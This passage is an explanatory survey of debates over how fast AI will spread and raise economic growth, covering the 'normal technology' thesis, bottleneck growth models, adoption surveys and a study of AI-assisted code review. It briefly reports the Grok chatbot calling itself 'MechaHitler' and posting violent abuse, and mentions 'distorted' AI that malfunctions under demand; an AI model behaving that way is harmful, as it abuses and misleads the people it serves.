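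Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute that AI could automate most of the economy all at once. When a machine takes over a task, the price of that task tends to fall, and people move to work that machines can't do yet. They expect more and more of that work to consist of directing and supervising AI. An exceptionalist will ask why AI couldn't supervise AI. They answer that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make business sense, and that regulators should require human control. If AI became reliable enough, the case for human control would rest only on regulation, which is a political choice.

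### What would count against the thesis

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people, and interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the paper, found this strange. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view.

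The thesis that AI is a normal technology can look impossible to refute because it survives both good and bad news about AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls the thesis "almost tautological" for anyone who already thinks that AI affects society through deployment, and that deployment has to pass through people and institutions. It describes this as a very weak claim, worth stating only because the opposing view seems just as self-evident to its supporters. The pseudonymous critic theahura (2026) makes much the same observation from the opposing side, writing in *AI is not a normal technology* that if AI can do everything people do, only better, it is almost a tautology that no jobs will be left.

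This defence works for the causal chain but not for the timetable. A new capability has to reach people through products and institutions, whether that takes six months or forty years. The claim that it will take decades is an ordinary empirical prediction, and someone could reject it while accepting every link in the chain. Narayanan and Kapoor blur this distinction when they say that anyone who shares their causal picture subscribes to the thesis.

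Mixing prediction with advice makes the thesis even harder to test. *Lab vs. Life* reduces it to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to an AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people won't cut corners on safety or take humans out of the loop. If a country did both and its economy changed within five years, Narayanan and Kapoor could say it had chosen badly. They do say that human choices could bring about radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*.

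The claim that no breakthrough should matter also seems too strong. Reliability and the ability to learn from a few examples are properties of the AI, and a method that greatly improved both would loosen two of the speed limits in the essay. It wouldn't speed up drug trials, but a lot of office work isn't constrained in the way drug trials are. The guide partly concedes this in a footnote, which says that the whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

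Narayanan and Kapoor have described something close to a test of their thesis. They want their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that evaluates AI agents, to show when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. Their claims about non-technical barriers would then be tested much more severely. If agents became that capable in accounting, for example, and the profession looked completely different three years later, the thesis would have failed in that field. If little had changed after ten years, the thesis would have strong support there.

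### The exchange with Scott Alexander

In the AI Futures Project's reply to the original essay, Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, doubts that people are cautious enough to slow AI down. He cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting violent abuse in July 2025. The company took it down briefly, then put it back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. He also cites doctors who use ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals.

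The guide questions how significant such use is. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. That is far below the 76 percent Alexander cites for clinical decisions, so the result depends heavily on how a survey words the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think second opinions are a sensible use, since even an unreliable AI can catch a doctor's error. They concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they argue that releasing a product to millions of people doesn't mean those people have changed how they work.

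Proponents of this view would count how many hours people use AI and for what. Alexander replies that time is a poor measure of importance, because people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon despite its importance. He adds that an official could draw up a tariff policy in one session with a chatbot, as some reporters suspected the Trump administration had done in April 2025. The administration denied it. Even if true, the story would show that AI can influence a large decision quickly, not that it can reorganise an economy.

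Alexander's argument about learning is stronger. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. He argues that self-driving cars took two decades because AI learns inefficiently from data, and that future AI need not share that weakness. He extends the point to social science, asking how efficient AI would have to become to learn something useful from the few hundred million conversations people have with ChatGPT every day. This is less convincing because, although conversations might reveal a lot about what people want and believe, they can't show what would happen under a policy nobody has tried.

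Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point, saying that he mostly "talks past us". Recursive self-improvement is central to his view and marginal to theirs, because they think outside obstacles would remain however good the AI became. Their complaint is fair on that subject, since Alexander says a superintelligent AI could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape, which assumes that intelligence can be turned into power, as they dispute. But the complaint is a poor answer to his argument about driving, which challenges their leading example on its own terms. The two sides are also partly discussing different users of AI, since armed forces matter a great deal to Alexander's forecast and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay expressly excludes military AI.

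### The objection to "normal"

Other critics think Narayanan and Kapoor concede too much to the AI industry. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education writer Audrey Watters (2026) recalls that their 2024 book was called *AI Snake Oil* and asks what changed. She suspects that society has got used to the deception, and doesn't believe that AI started working as advertised.

Watters mainly objects to the story that the word "normal" implies, in which AI is the latest in a line of mundane technologies and science moves inevitably towards progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, whose *Forces of Production* describes how corporate and military interests shaped automation in post-war America. In Noble's account, engineers anticipated what powerful people wanted because that was how they got to practise their profession. Watters says that people who promise abundance from AI and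 people who warn of doom both wrongly tell the public that it has no choice.

She concedes that her reading may be ungenerous, and in places it is. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and they state in their guide that normal doesn't mean mundane. Her blanket claim that AI doesn't work as advertised is also hard to defend in 2026. But she is right that their framework deals more with how AI should spread than with whether a school, for example, should want it. In his talk, Narayanan urged governments to promote diffusion, although he also told them to worry about unchecked capitalism instead of superintelligence. If enough schools refused AI, their refusal would count as slow adoption in the chain, whether or not they had good reasons.

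### Where the view stands now

By October 2026 the idea was prominent enough that The Ezra Klein Show had Narayanan on to explain it, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). On 10 November he, Kapoor and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani launched the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit research organisation.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the lab four theses:

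- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
- The speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in AI's abilities will.
- Existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform.
- Managing AI's risks takes many defences, and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, is only one. The most neglected is resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

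They also place the lab on a chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks. The top left holds people who expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks, including many AI chief executives and, surprisingly, some of the industry's fiercest critics. The bottom right holds people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. STABL places itself in the top right, where it thinks too little work is being done.

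In medicine, the top-left view is that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. The bottom-right reply is often only that clinical trials take years. STABL's next questions are whether researchers could replace some testing with computer simulation and whether regulators could work differently. These questions matter because outside obstacles can outlast technical ones. Kapoor and colleagues say, for example, that self-driving cars are now safer than human drivers but still meet resistance.

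The chart is slightly slanted in its makers' favor, since it implies that anyone in another corner has failed to take something seriously. This is particularly unfair to Amodei. Kapoor and colleagues cite his essay as an example of the top-left view, which they say often ignores bottlenecks, but he discussed bottlenecks at length when he predicted a century's progress within a few years. He disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues about how much bottlenecks will slow progress.

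The emphasis has changed since 2025. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted the argument about slow economic effects but not the reassurance about safety. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that these had always been separate arguments. A company has to reorganise before it gains much from AI, but an attacker can do harm without that delay. They now say plainly that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, and they rely instead on building up society's defences.

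The 2025 essay gave recursive self-improvement a few sentences, and the guide said the field was nowhere close to it, but STABL's first research question is now how to measure progress towards it. Kapoor and colleagues remain sceptical but want early warning in case they are wrong. In their first tests, AI agents could not yet do open-ended research.

They have also turned from describing bottlenecks to trying to remove them, which is in slight tension with the original forecast. If STABL helps to speed up drug testing and reform slow institutions, AI's effects will arrive sooner than they otherwise would, and perhaps sooner than the essay's forecast of decades. The lab's four theses give no timescale.

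## The case that AI can advance rapidly while growth stays moderate

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and institutions to delay AI's effects. Several growth economists also expect moderate growth, but much of their argument would apply even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow. Moll and Imas describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think its abilities have already begun to explode, but they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years. An economy needs many different things, and making some of them almost free does little to supply the others.

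### Baumol's cost disease

Playing a Haydn string quartet takes four musicians about half an hour, just as it did in the eighteenth century, but a factory worker produces many times more in that time than his great-grandfather did. Orchestras have to pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so concert tickets keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The economist William Baumol described this "cost disease" in the 1960s, and it also affects nursing, teaching and haircuts.

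Baumol's cost disease also slows growth. Suppose people spend half their money on goods whose makers become 10 percent more productive every year, and half on services whose productivity never improves. The economy grows by 5 percent a year at first. As goods get cheaper, people buy more of them, but not enough to keep goods' share of spending from falling. If the elasticity of substitution between goods and services is one half, goods make up only 28 percent of spending after 20 years and 13 percent after 40. Growth falls to 2.8 percent and then to 1.3 percent, even though productivity in making goods still rises by 10 percent a year.

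Farming has followed this path, with its share of output and jobs shrinking towards zero as farms became vastly more productive. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth ultimately depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

### What happens if half the work becomes free

Economists can put the same idea into a formula. Let *A* be the output of the tasks that AI takes over, *H* the output of the tasks that people still do, and *w* the weight of AI's tasks in the economy. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, total output Y is a weighted harmonic mean:

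1/Y = w/A + (1 − w)/H

Similarly, if a car could cover half its route instantly, its average speed would only double, because the other half would take as long as before.

If A and H both start at one and A then becomes infinite, the first term vanishes and output becomes 1/(1 − w). Output doubles if AI takes over half the weight and rises tenfold if it takes over 90 percent. Spread over 15 years, those gains add about 4.7 and 16.6 percent a year to growth, and then they stop. When AI takes over half the weight, most of the gain also comes early. Making those tasks ten times as productive multiplies output by 1.8, and making them infinitely productive only raises that to 2.

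So bottlenecks don't rule out double-digit growth. A great deal depends on how much work is left over, and on the elasticity. For an elasticity of σ, the multiple becomes 1/(1 − w) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ):

| Elasticity | Output if half becomes limitless | Added growth over 15 years | Output if 90 percent becomes limitless | Added growth over 15 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.2% a year | 1.8 times | 3.9% a year |
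| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.0% a year | 2.7 times | 6.8% a year |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4.7% a year | 10 times | 16.6% a year |
| 0.6 | 2.8 times | 7.2% a year | 32 times | 25.9% a year |

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, yet GDP rises by only 19 percent. An elasticity of substitution of 0.2 reproduces that figure. At 0.6, close to the default in Epoch AI's GATE model, the same change would nearly triple output.

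The example's most questionable assumption is that the output of human tasks stays fixed. If AI did half of all tasks, the people who used to do them could move to the other half. If they all moved and were as good at the new work as the people already there, then with an elasticity of one half, output would quadruple instead of doubling. In the 90 percent case, it would rise a hundredfold. Over 15 years, those increases amount to growth of 9.7 and 36 percent a year. A realistic case lies somewhere between full reallocation and none, since some workers would move but an accountant can't become an electrician in a month. Different assumptions about reallocation explain much of the gap between GATE's results and the calculations that show less growth.

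### Steady growth with nearly everything automated

Machines have been taking over work for 200 years. Simple models of automation imply that growth and the share of income going to owners of capital should have kept rising, but both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion, Jones and Jones built the bottleneck model to explain this stability.

In the paper's main example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy gets ever closer to full automation without reaching it, and growth stays steady. Machines make more and more goods, but the prices of those goods fall so far that their share of spending stops rising, and capital's share of income levels off at about a third. Workers earn the other two thirds because their tasks are the scarce ones, even as the share of tasks they do shrinks toward zero.

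This result depends on the speed of automation. If machines took over tasks much faster, capital's share would keep climbing. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that economists don't know which speed to assume. They apply the same reasoning to research, where the steps AI can't do may prevent an explosion of new ideas.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to supply the missing history. They divide the US economy into tasks that either machines or people can do. A firm switches a task to machines once machines become the cheaper option. At the moment of the switch the two cost the same, so switching gains the firm nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the person hardly does:

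total factor productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

In US private business since 1950, total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, and capital earned 35 percent of income. Jones and Tonetti put baseline growth, which includes people getting better at their tasks, at about −0.1 percent. Machines must therefore have improved at least 3.7 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had stopped switching new tasks to machines in 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with machines improving at their historical rate, because the tasks not done by machines would soon have limited the gains.

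There are no official statistics on how many tasks firms automate each year, so Jones and Tonetti based these estimates on answers from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Other economists' estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in this model the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour. They also point to the share of business income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3 percent, even as computing power grew enormously. Computing got cheaper faster than people found new uses for it, as we would expect if the elasticity is below one. This may be the best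 single piece of evidence that growth will stay moderate, although the pattern might not hold for a technology that can take over many more tasks than a spreadsheet can.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future under two sets of assumptions. In both, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. The other simulation assumes AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where total factor productivity grew by 12.8 percent a year between 1987 and 2017. Growth then explodes, but only once machines take over the last human tasks, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

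*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes figures from an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti, in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Jones and Tonetti label their numbers preliminary, so it would be a mistake to treat 2060 as a forecast. The more durable finding is that even when a model produces a mathematical explosion in growth, the explosion can be decades away.

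Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts the structure of this model but disputes its inputs. Jones expects people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as calming a confused dementia patient, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The main evidence is a graph from the research group METR showing a rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The graph mostly covers computer work, so extending it to wiring and dementia care is a large step. If the prediction is right, though, Jones's model implies very fast growth.

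### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they say must all hold for a growth explosion to happen in practice.

For growth to be more than moderate, automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. Moll and Imas stress that AI is unlike a million new workers arriving in a country. New workers could drive buses or fit boilers if those jobs paid well, but most AI can so far work only through a computer.

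Rapid growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. Growth will slow if their money goes instead to messy jobs that machines can't do, goods that need scarce land or minerals, or services that people want from other people. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a growing "relational sector", in which customers pay partly for the human provider. For example, someone may go to a café to see a particular barista, even if a robot could make a perfect coffee. Imas compares this shift to the one that moved 40 percent of American workers off farms.

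Someone has to buy the output, and firms have to invest in producing it. The economist Diane Coyle asks what all the extra output would be for. Her question matters because GDP counts only what somebody pays for or invests in. After 15 years of 16.6 percent annual growth, Americans would have to consume and invest ten times as much as they do now. People in 1900 couldn't have listed what their descendants would buy, so our inability to name future purchases is weak evidence that people wouldn't make them. Most of the world's population could also easily use several times its present income. But poor people can't buy more unless they receive some of the new income, and they may not if most of it goes to the owners of machines.

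Investment is just as uncertain. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which annual growth depends on how saving responds to automation.

Moll and Imas also require that AI-driven cyberattacks not destroy much economic value. Growth models usually leave out these losses, even though the abilities that let AI write software also help it break into computer systems.

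Finally, Moll and Imas say that AI has to automate research and so make technology improve explosively. This is the weakest of their conditions. GATE has no technological progress of this kind and still produces growth above 20 percent. In Anthropic's "extreme" scenario, growth reaches 15 percent although faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity. Explosive technological progress may be necessary for double-digit growth to last, but a few very fast years seem possible without it. Their case for the other conditions is stronger, particularly the need for people to keep buying what machines make.

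### A bet on growth through 2033

Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which he and others agreed to in August. One side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year. The bet uses the previous peak so that an ordinary recovery from a deep recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, in case official statistics ever count AI systems as people.

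The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. At those odds, betting on fast growth is worthwhile for anyone who puts its chances above 20 percent.

The wager tests only part of Moll and Imas's claim. If growth per person were 12 percent every year until 2033, Moll would win even though growth had stayed above the 10 percent that he and Imas call extremely unlikely. But he would lose $40,000 if growth were extraordinary for a single year and then slumped, which would not show that fast growth can last.

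### Acemoglu's smaller number

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT. Acemoglu (2024) argued that nobody can say much about what AI will do 20 or 30 years from now, but that its effects over the next decade would come mostly from existing technologies and improvements to them. Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, quotes his conclusion that the effect on GDP would be "nontrivial, but modest".

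MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lays out the sum:

20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% = 0.66%

"The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percent a year. The estimate multiplies four figures: AI can affect tasks worth 20 percent of GDP, firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those, they will save 27 percent of labour costs on each one, and labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the value of the work. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent instead and got 6.8 percent over ten years, about ten times as much.

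The 27 percent saving is clearly out of date. It came from experiments with early chatbots, which helped people write documents and answer customers, while today's agents can work through long software projects with little help. The 20 percent is probably too low for the same reason, since it reflects judgements about what language models could do in 2023. The labour share doesn't have this problem. The 23 percent is not obviously too low either, even though it came from a study of computer vision, a different kind of AI. It depends on whether firms find automation worthwhile, and a more capable model doesn't guarantee that they will.

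The share of feasible tasks that firms actually automate matters a great deal. If AI affected half of all tasks and the saving were three times Acemoglu's, but firms still automated only 23 percent of what they could, the formula would give about 5 percent over ten years. That is seven times his estimate, but still only half a percentage point a year. The formula counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and faster research.

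Acemoglu's view has changed little. In a July 2026 essay, which appeared in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he predicts that AI will be able to fully replace less than 5 percent of work within ten years. He recalls that Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program, was about 95 percent accurate in 1997, but consumers gained almost nothing from such software for two decades because of corporate takeovers, poorly chosen markets and compatibility problems. His forecast is low partly because he thinks the industry's fixation on replacing people will waste much of AI's potential. He would rather have developers build AI that complements workers, such as a tool that predicts where a teacher's pupils will struggle.

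In October 2026 Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, and the economist Joshua Gans answered them. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) reprints both sides. Acemoglu suspects that AI companies are creating "distorted intelligence", impressive systems that become more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them. According to Gans, Acemoglu wants AI's use restricted to safe domains.

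Gans replies that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, which is what AI safety researchers have long feared. He objects that walls would stop people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few. Without experiments, he says, most people would never have heard of today's AI, let alone used it. He would deal with the harms as they appear, much as societies manage people's distortions.

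The disagreement between Acemoglu and Gans bears on the 23 percent figure, though they weren't arguing about growth rates. If AI is as brittle as Acemoglu suspects, fewer uses will be profitable, and walls would reduce the number further. Gans is right that firms discover profitable uses by trying things. His optimism about managing harm afterwards is less convincing where one failure could do great damage, as in a power grid. Acemoglu agrees that AI is "potentially very important and transformative", and argues that this is why democratic institutions should help decide its direction.

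### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues wrote their scenarios for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company that makes Claude. Charles Jones, a leading advocate of the bottleneck argument, worked on them, although Anthropic's chief executive expects much faster growth. The scenarios run to 2030, and the group doesn't say how likely each one is. In the model, AI can do only cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half.

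Acemoglu's inputs make a useful comparison:

| | Acemoglu | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those on which firms use it | 23% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving on each task | 27% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Rise in total factor productivity | 0.66% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
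| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | n/a | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |

GDP rises by more than productivity because AI raises the return on investment, so the economy also adds capital. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to the unemployment rate. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 4 percent. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Labour's share of income falls in all three scenarios, from 60 to 45 percent in the extreme one.

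Wages in the extreme scenario show Baumol's disease. Cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less than they would without AI, while everyone else, including builders and electricians, earns 34 percent more. This is because AI has made office work abundant while other kinds of labor are scarce.

Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so today's quiet labour market is compatible with any of them. The model also leaves out several things that could change the results in either direction, including rapid progress in robotics, which would relieve the shortage of manual workers, and the fall in demand when people lose their jobs. Its scenario of fifteen percent growth with a fifth of office workers unemployed is optimistic, because their lost spending could cause a recession.

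### Whether bottlenecks last

Exceptionalists reply that bottlenecks create an incentive to automate them. If electricians' pay rises by a third, a robot that can do their work becomes more valuable, and companies will put more AI effort into building one. On this view, the remaining tasks are bottlenecks only until the reward for automating them is large enough.

Jones and Tonetti already allow for much of this. Firms in their model automate a task when machines become cheaper than people, so higher wages bring automation forward, and growth still reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 in the slower simulation. The reply therefore works only if AI also makes robots and other machines improve much faster than they have in the past. High wages encourage firms to try to automate work but don't guarantee that they will succeed; hospitals have long had strong reasons to automate nursing, yet they still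 rely on nurses.

Another reply is that people will change what they buy. When concert tickets are expensive, most listeners play a recording instead. If people are willing enough to swap scarce things for cheap ones, the elasticity rises above one, the cheap part of the economy takes a growing share of spending, and Baumol's disease runs in reverse. Historically, spending has mostly shifted the other way, as with food and computing, and Imas's argument about human services implies that it would shift further toward what is scarce. This also matters for Bayesian Investor's prediction, because GDP includes whatever people pay for. Parents' insistence on a human kindergarten teacher can hold back measured growth whether or not the rest of the economy depends on her work.

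A third objection, about timing, is harder to answer. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* suggests that rapid but partial automation could cause a short burst of explosive growth even if bottlenecks remain. In the harmonic-mean example, automating half the economy only doubles output. But if that doubling took three years instead of 15, output would grow 26 percent a year, well above the threshold in Moll's bet. So bottlenecks alone can't keep growth moderate over the next decade. Automation also has to arrive gradually, and to argue that it will, Moll and Imas must rely on many of the same adoption delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

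## Whether AI is spreading and raising output faster than earlier technologies

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there are now four years of data for checking predictions of delay. Measured by number of users, AI has spread faster than the personal computer (PC) or the internet. But it still assists users for only a small part of their working time, and its effect on national output is hard to find.

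### How many people use AI, and for how much of the week

Economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed US adults aged 18 to 64 every quarter since August 2024. In the first round, nearly 40 percent had used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code on request. The Harvard Gazette (2024) compared this with 20 percent for the internet after two years and for the PC after three.

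AI's lead over the PC is smaller at work. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports 28 percent AI use on the job after two years, which it calls similar to the 25 percent for PCs. The 2026 version of Bick and his colleagues' survey paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, concludes that AI has outpaced the PC at work too, though by less than it has overall.

These comparisons favour AI because an office in 1984 had to spend well over a thousand dollars on a PC, whereas anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT for free. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) attributes AI's speed partly to existing digital infrastructure and partly to people being able to use it just by typing or speaking. According to the report, the PC took about 20 years to reach most American homes. Generative AI passed half of working-age adults in the spring of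 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. The weak claim, that AI spreads faster than earlier technologies, is therefore true of first use. But because first use is almost free, its speed is a poor guide to how quickly the more expensive steps will follow.

The answer changes a good deal with the measure. The first two rows below come from Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, and from the companion series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The others come from the same survey, by way of the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

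| Measure | Second half of 2024 | Spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for their job last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours in which AI helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours that AI saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

A saving of 2.2 percent is 53 minutes of a 40-hour week. That is an average over all workers, including the majority who don't use AI in a given week. If all the savings went to the 39 percent who used it, they saved an average of a little over two hours each.

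Productivity growth depends on how quickly the share of work hours saved by AI rises, and that share has risen slowly. Even if workers had used all the saved time to produce more, the rise from 1.6 to 2.2 percent of hours would have added only about a third of a percentage point a year to growth in output per hour. The true effect could be larger, because the survey doesn't measure whether AI made the work better. It could also be smaller, because respondents are guessing how long a task would have taken without AI, and some presumably spend the saved time on something else.

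AI use is also spread thinly across jobs. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. The share of workers using it reaches half in only 40 percent of occupations, and for fewer than 3 percent of individual job tasks. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90 percent of users open an AI tool every week but only about a quarter do so daily. Two of the three surveys it tracks show use at work rising towards 50 percent, and the third shows it falling.

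### What firms report

Surveys of firms vary even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau. At almost the same time, central banks and researchers in four countries surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives, and 69 percent said their business used AI (American Action Forum, *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*).

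Both figures may be accurate. The Census Bureau asks whether a firm has used AI in the past two weeks, and large firms are more likely to say yes, so the result depends on how many small firms a survey includes. It also depends on the wording of the question. Allen's note for the Federal Reserve explains that the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it widened the question to cover any business function. A firm that used a chatbot only to draft job advertisements could have answered no in October and yes in December.

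Most firms that use AI use it lightly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write that adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI either not very intensively or not at all. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and also found adoption "widespread but shallow".

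In the second quarter of 2026, 47 percent of US employees told the polling company Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI tools, up from 41 percent one quarter earlier, according to Human Progress. Gallup notes that organisations had previously adopted AI more slowly than individuals. Executives expect less change than that increase might suggest. In the Stanford lab's summary of interviews across seven countries, only 4 percent of firms, on net, expect to go from using no AI to using some within three years. Executives in most of the countries even forecast lower use of generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with the other evidence and may reflect how they label their tools.

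Anthropic's Economic Index, which analyses how people use its Claude models, shows that heavy use is still concentrated in a narrow range of jobs. People in computing and mathematical jobs make up about 4 percent of US employment, but Anthropic (2026) attributes roughly 30 percent of Claude use to them. Claude is popular with programmers, so the index probably overstates how concentrated AI use is in general. Still, if AI is already having large effects on work, they should appear in software first.

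The index also gives some support to the idea that AI can take over whole tasks once a firm has connected it properly. Appel and colleagues found that businesses handed over a task to complete in 77 percent of the requests they sent to Claude through their own software, while people using the chat website did so in about half of theirs. Complex uses also depended on giving the model the right background information. To provide it, some firms would have to modernise their data and gather what their employees know, and Appel and colleagues suggest that the cost may hold back adoption.

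### From writing code to releasing software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version.

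The developers reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers each opened about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 by April 2026. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person started using AI tools, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once. It could have come from AI indirectly, for instance through automated reviewing, or from something else.

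Very little of the gain was immediate. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using the tools and kept rising with further use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5 and 26 percent, and light users gained nothing, although unusually productive people may simply have used AI more. Developers gained 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 and 12 percent in older ones, though the latter gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Electric motors similarly helped new factories more than old ones full of shafts and belts.

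The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers apparently didn't hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The number of pull requests at the company tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the average reviewer's load doubled. The company coped largely by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an automated tool reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 percent, and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comments.

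This is one of the few real tests of whether AI can supervise AI, and so far the company's code does not seem to have suffered. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But the share of undone changes is a crude measure that would miss security holes and code that is merely hard to maintain. The setting was also very favourable, since the company put no limit on spending on AI tools and had plenty of new code, and He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry.

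*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 developers and found that 78 percent reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

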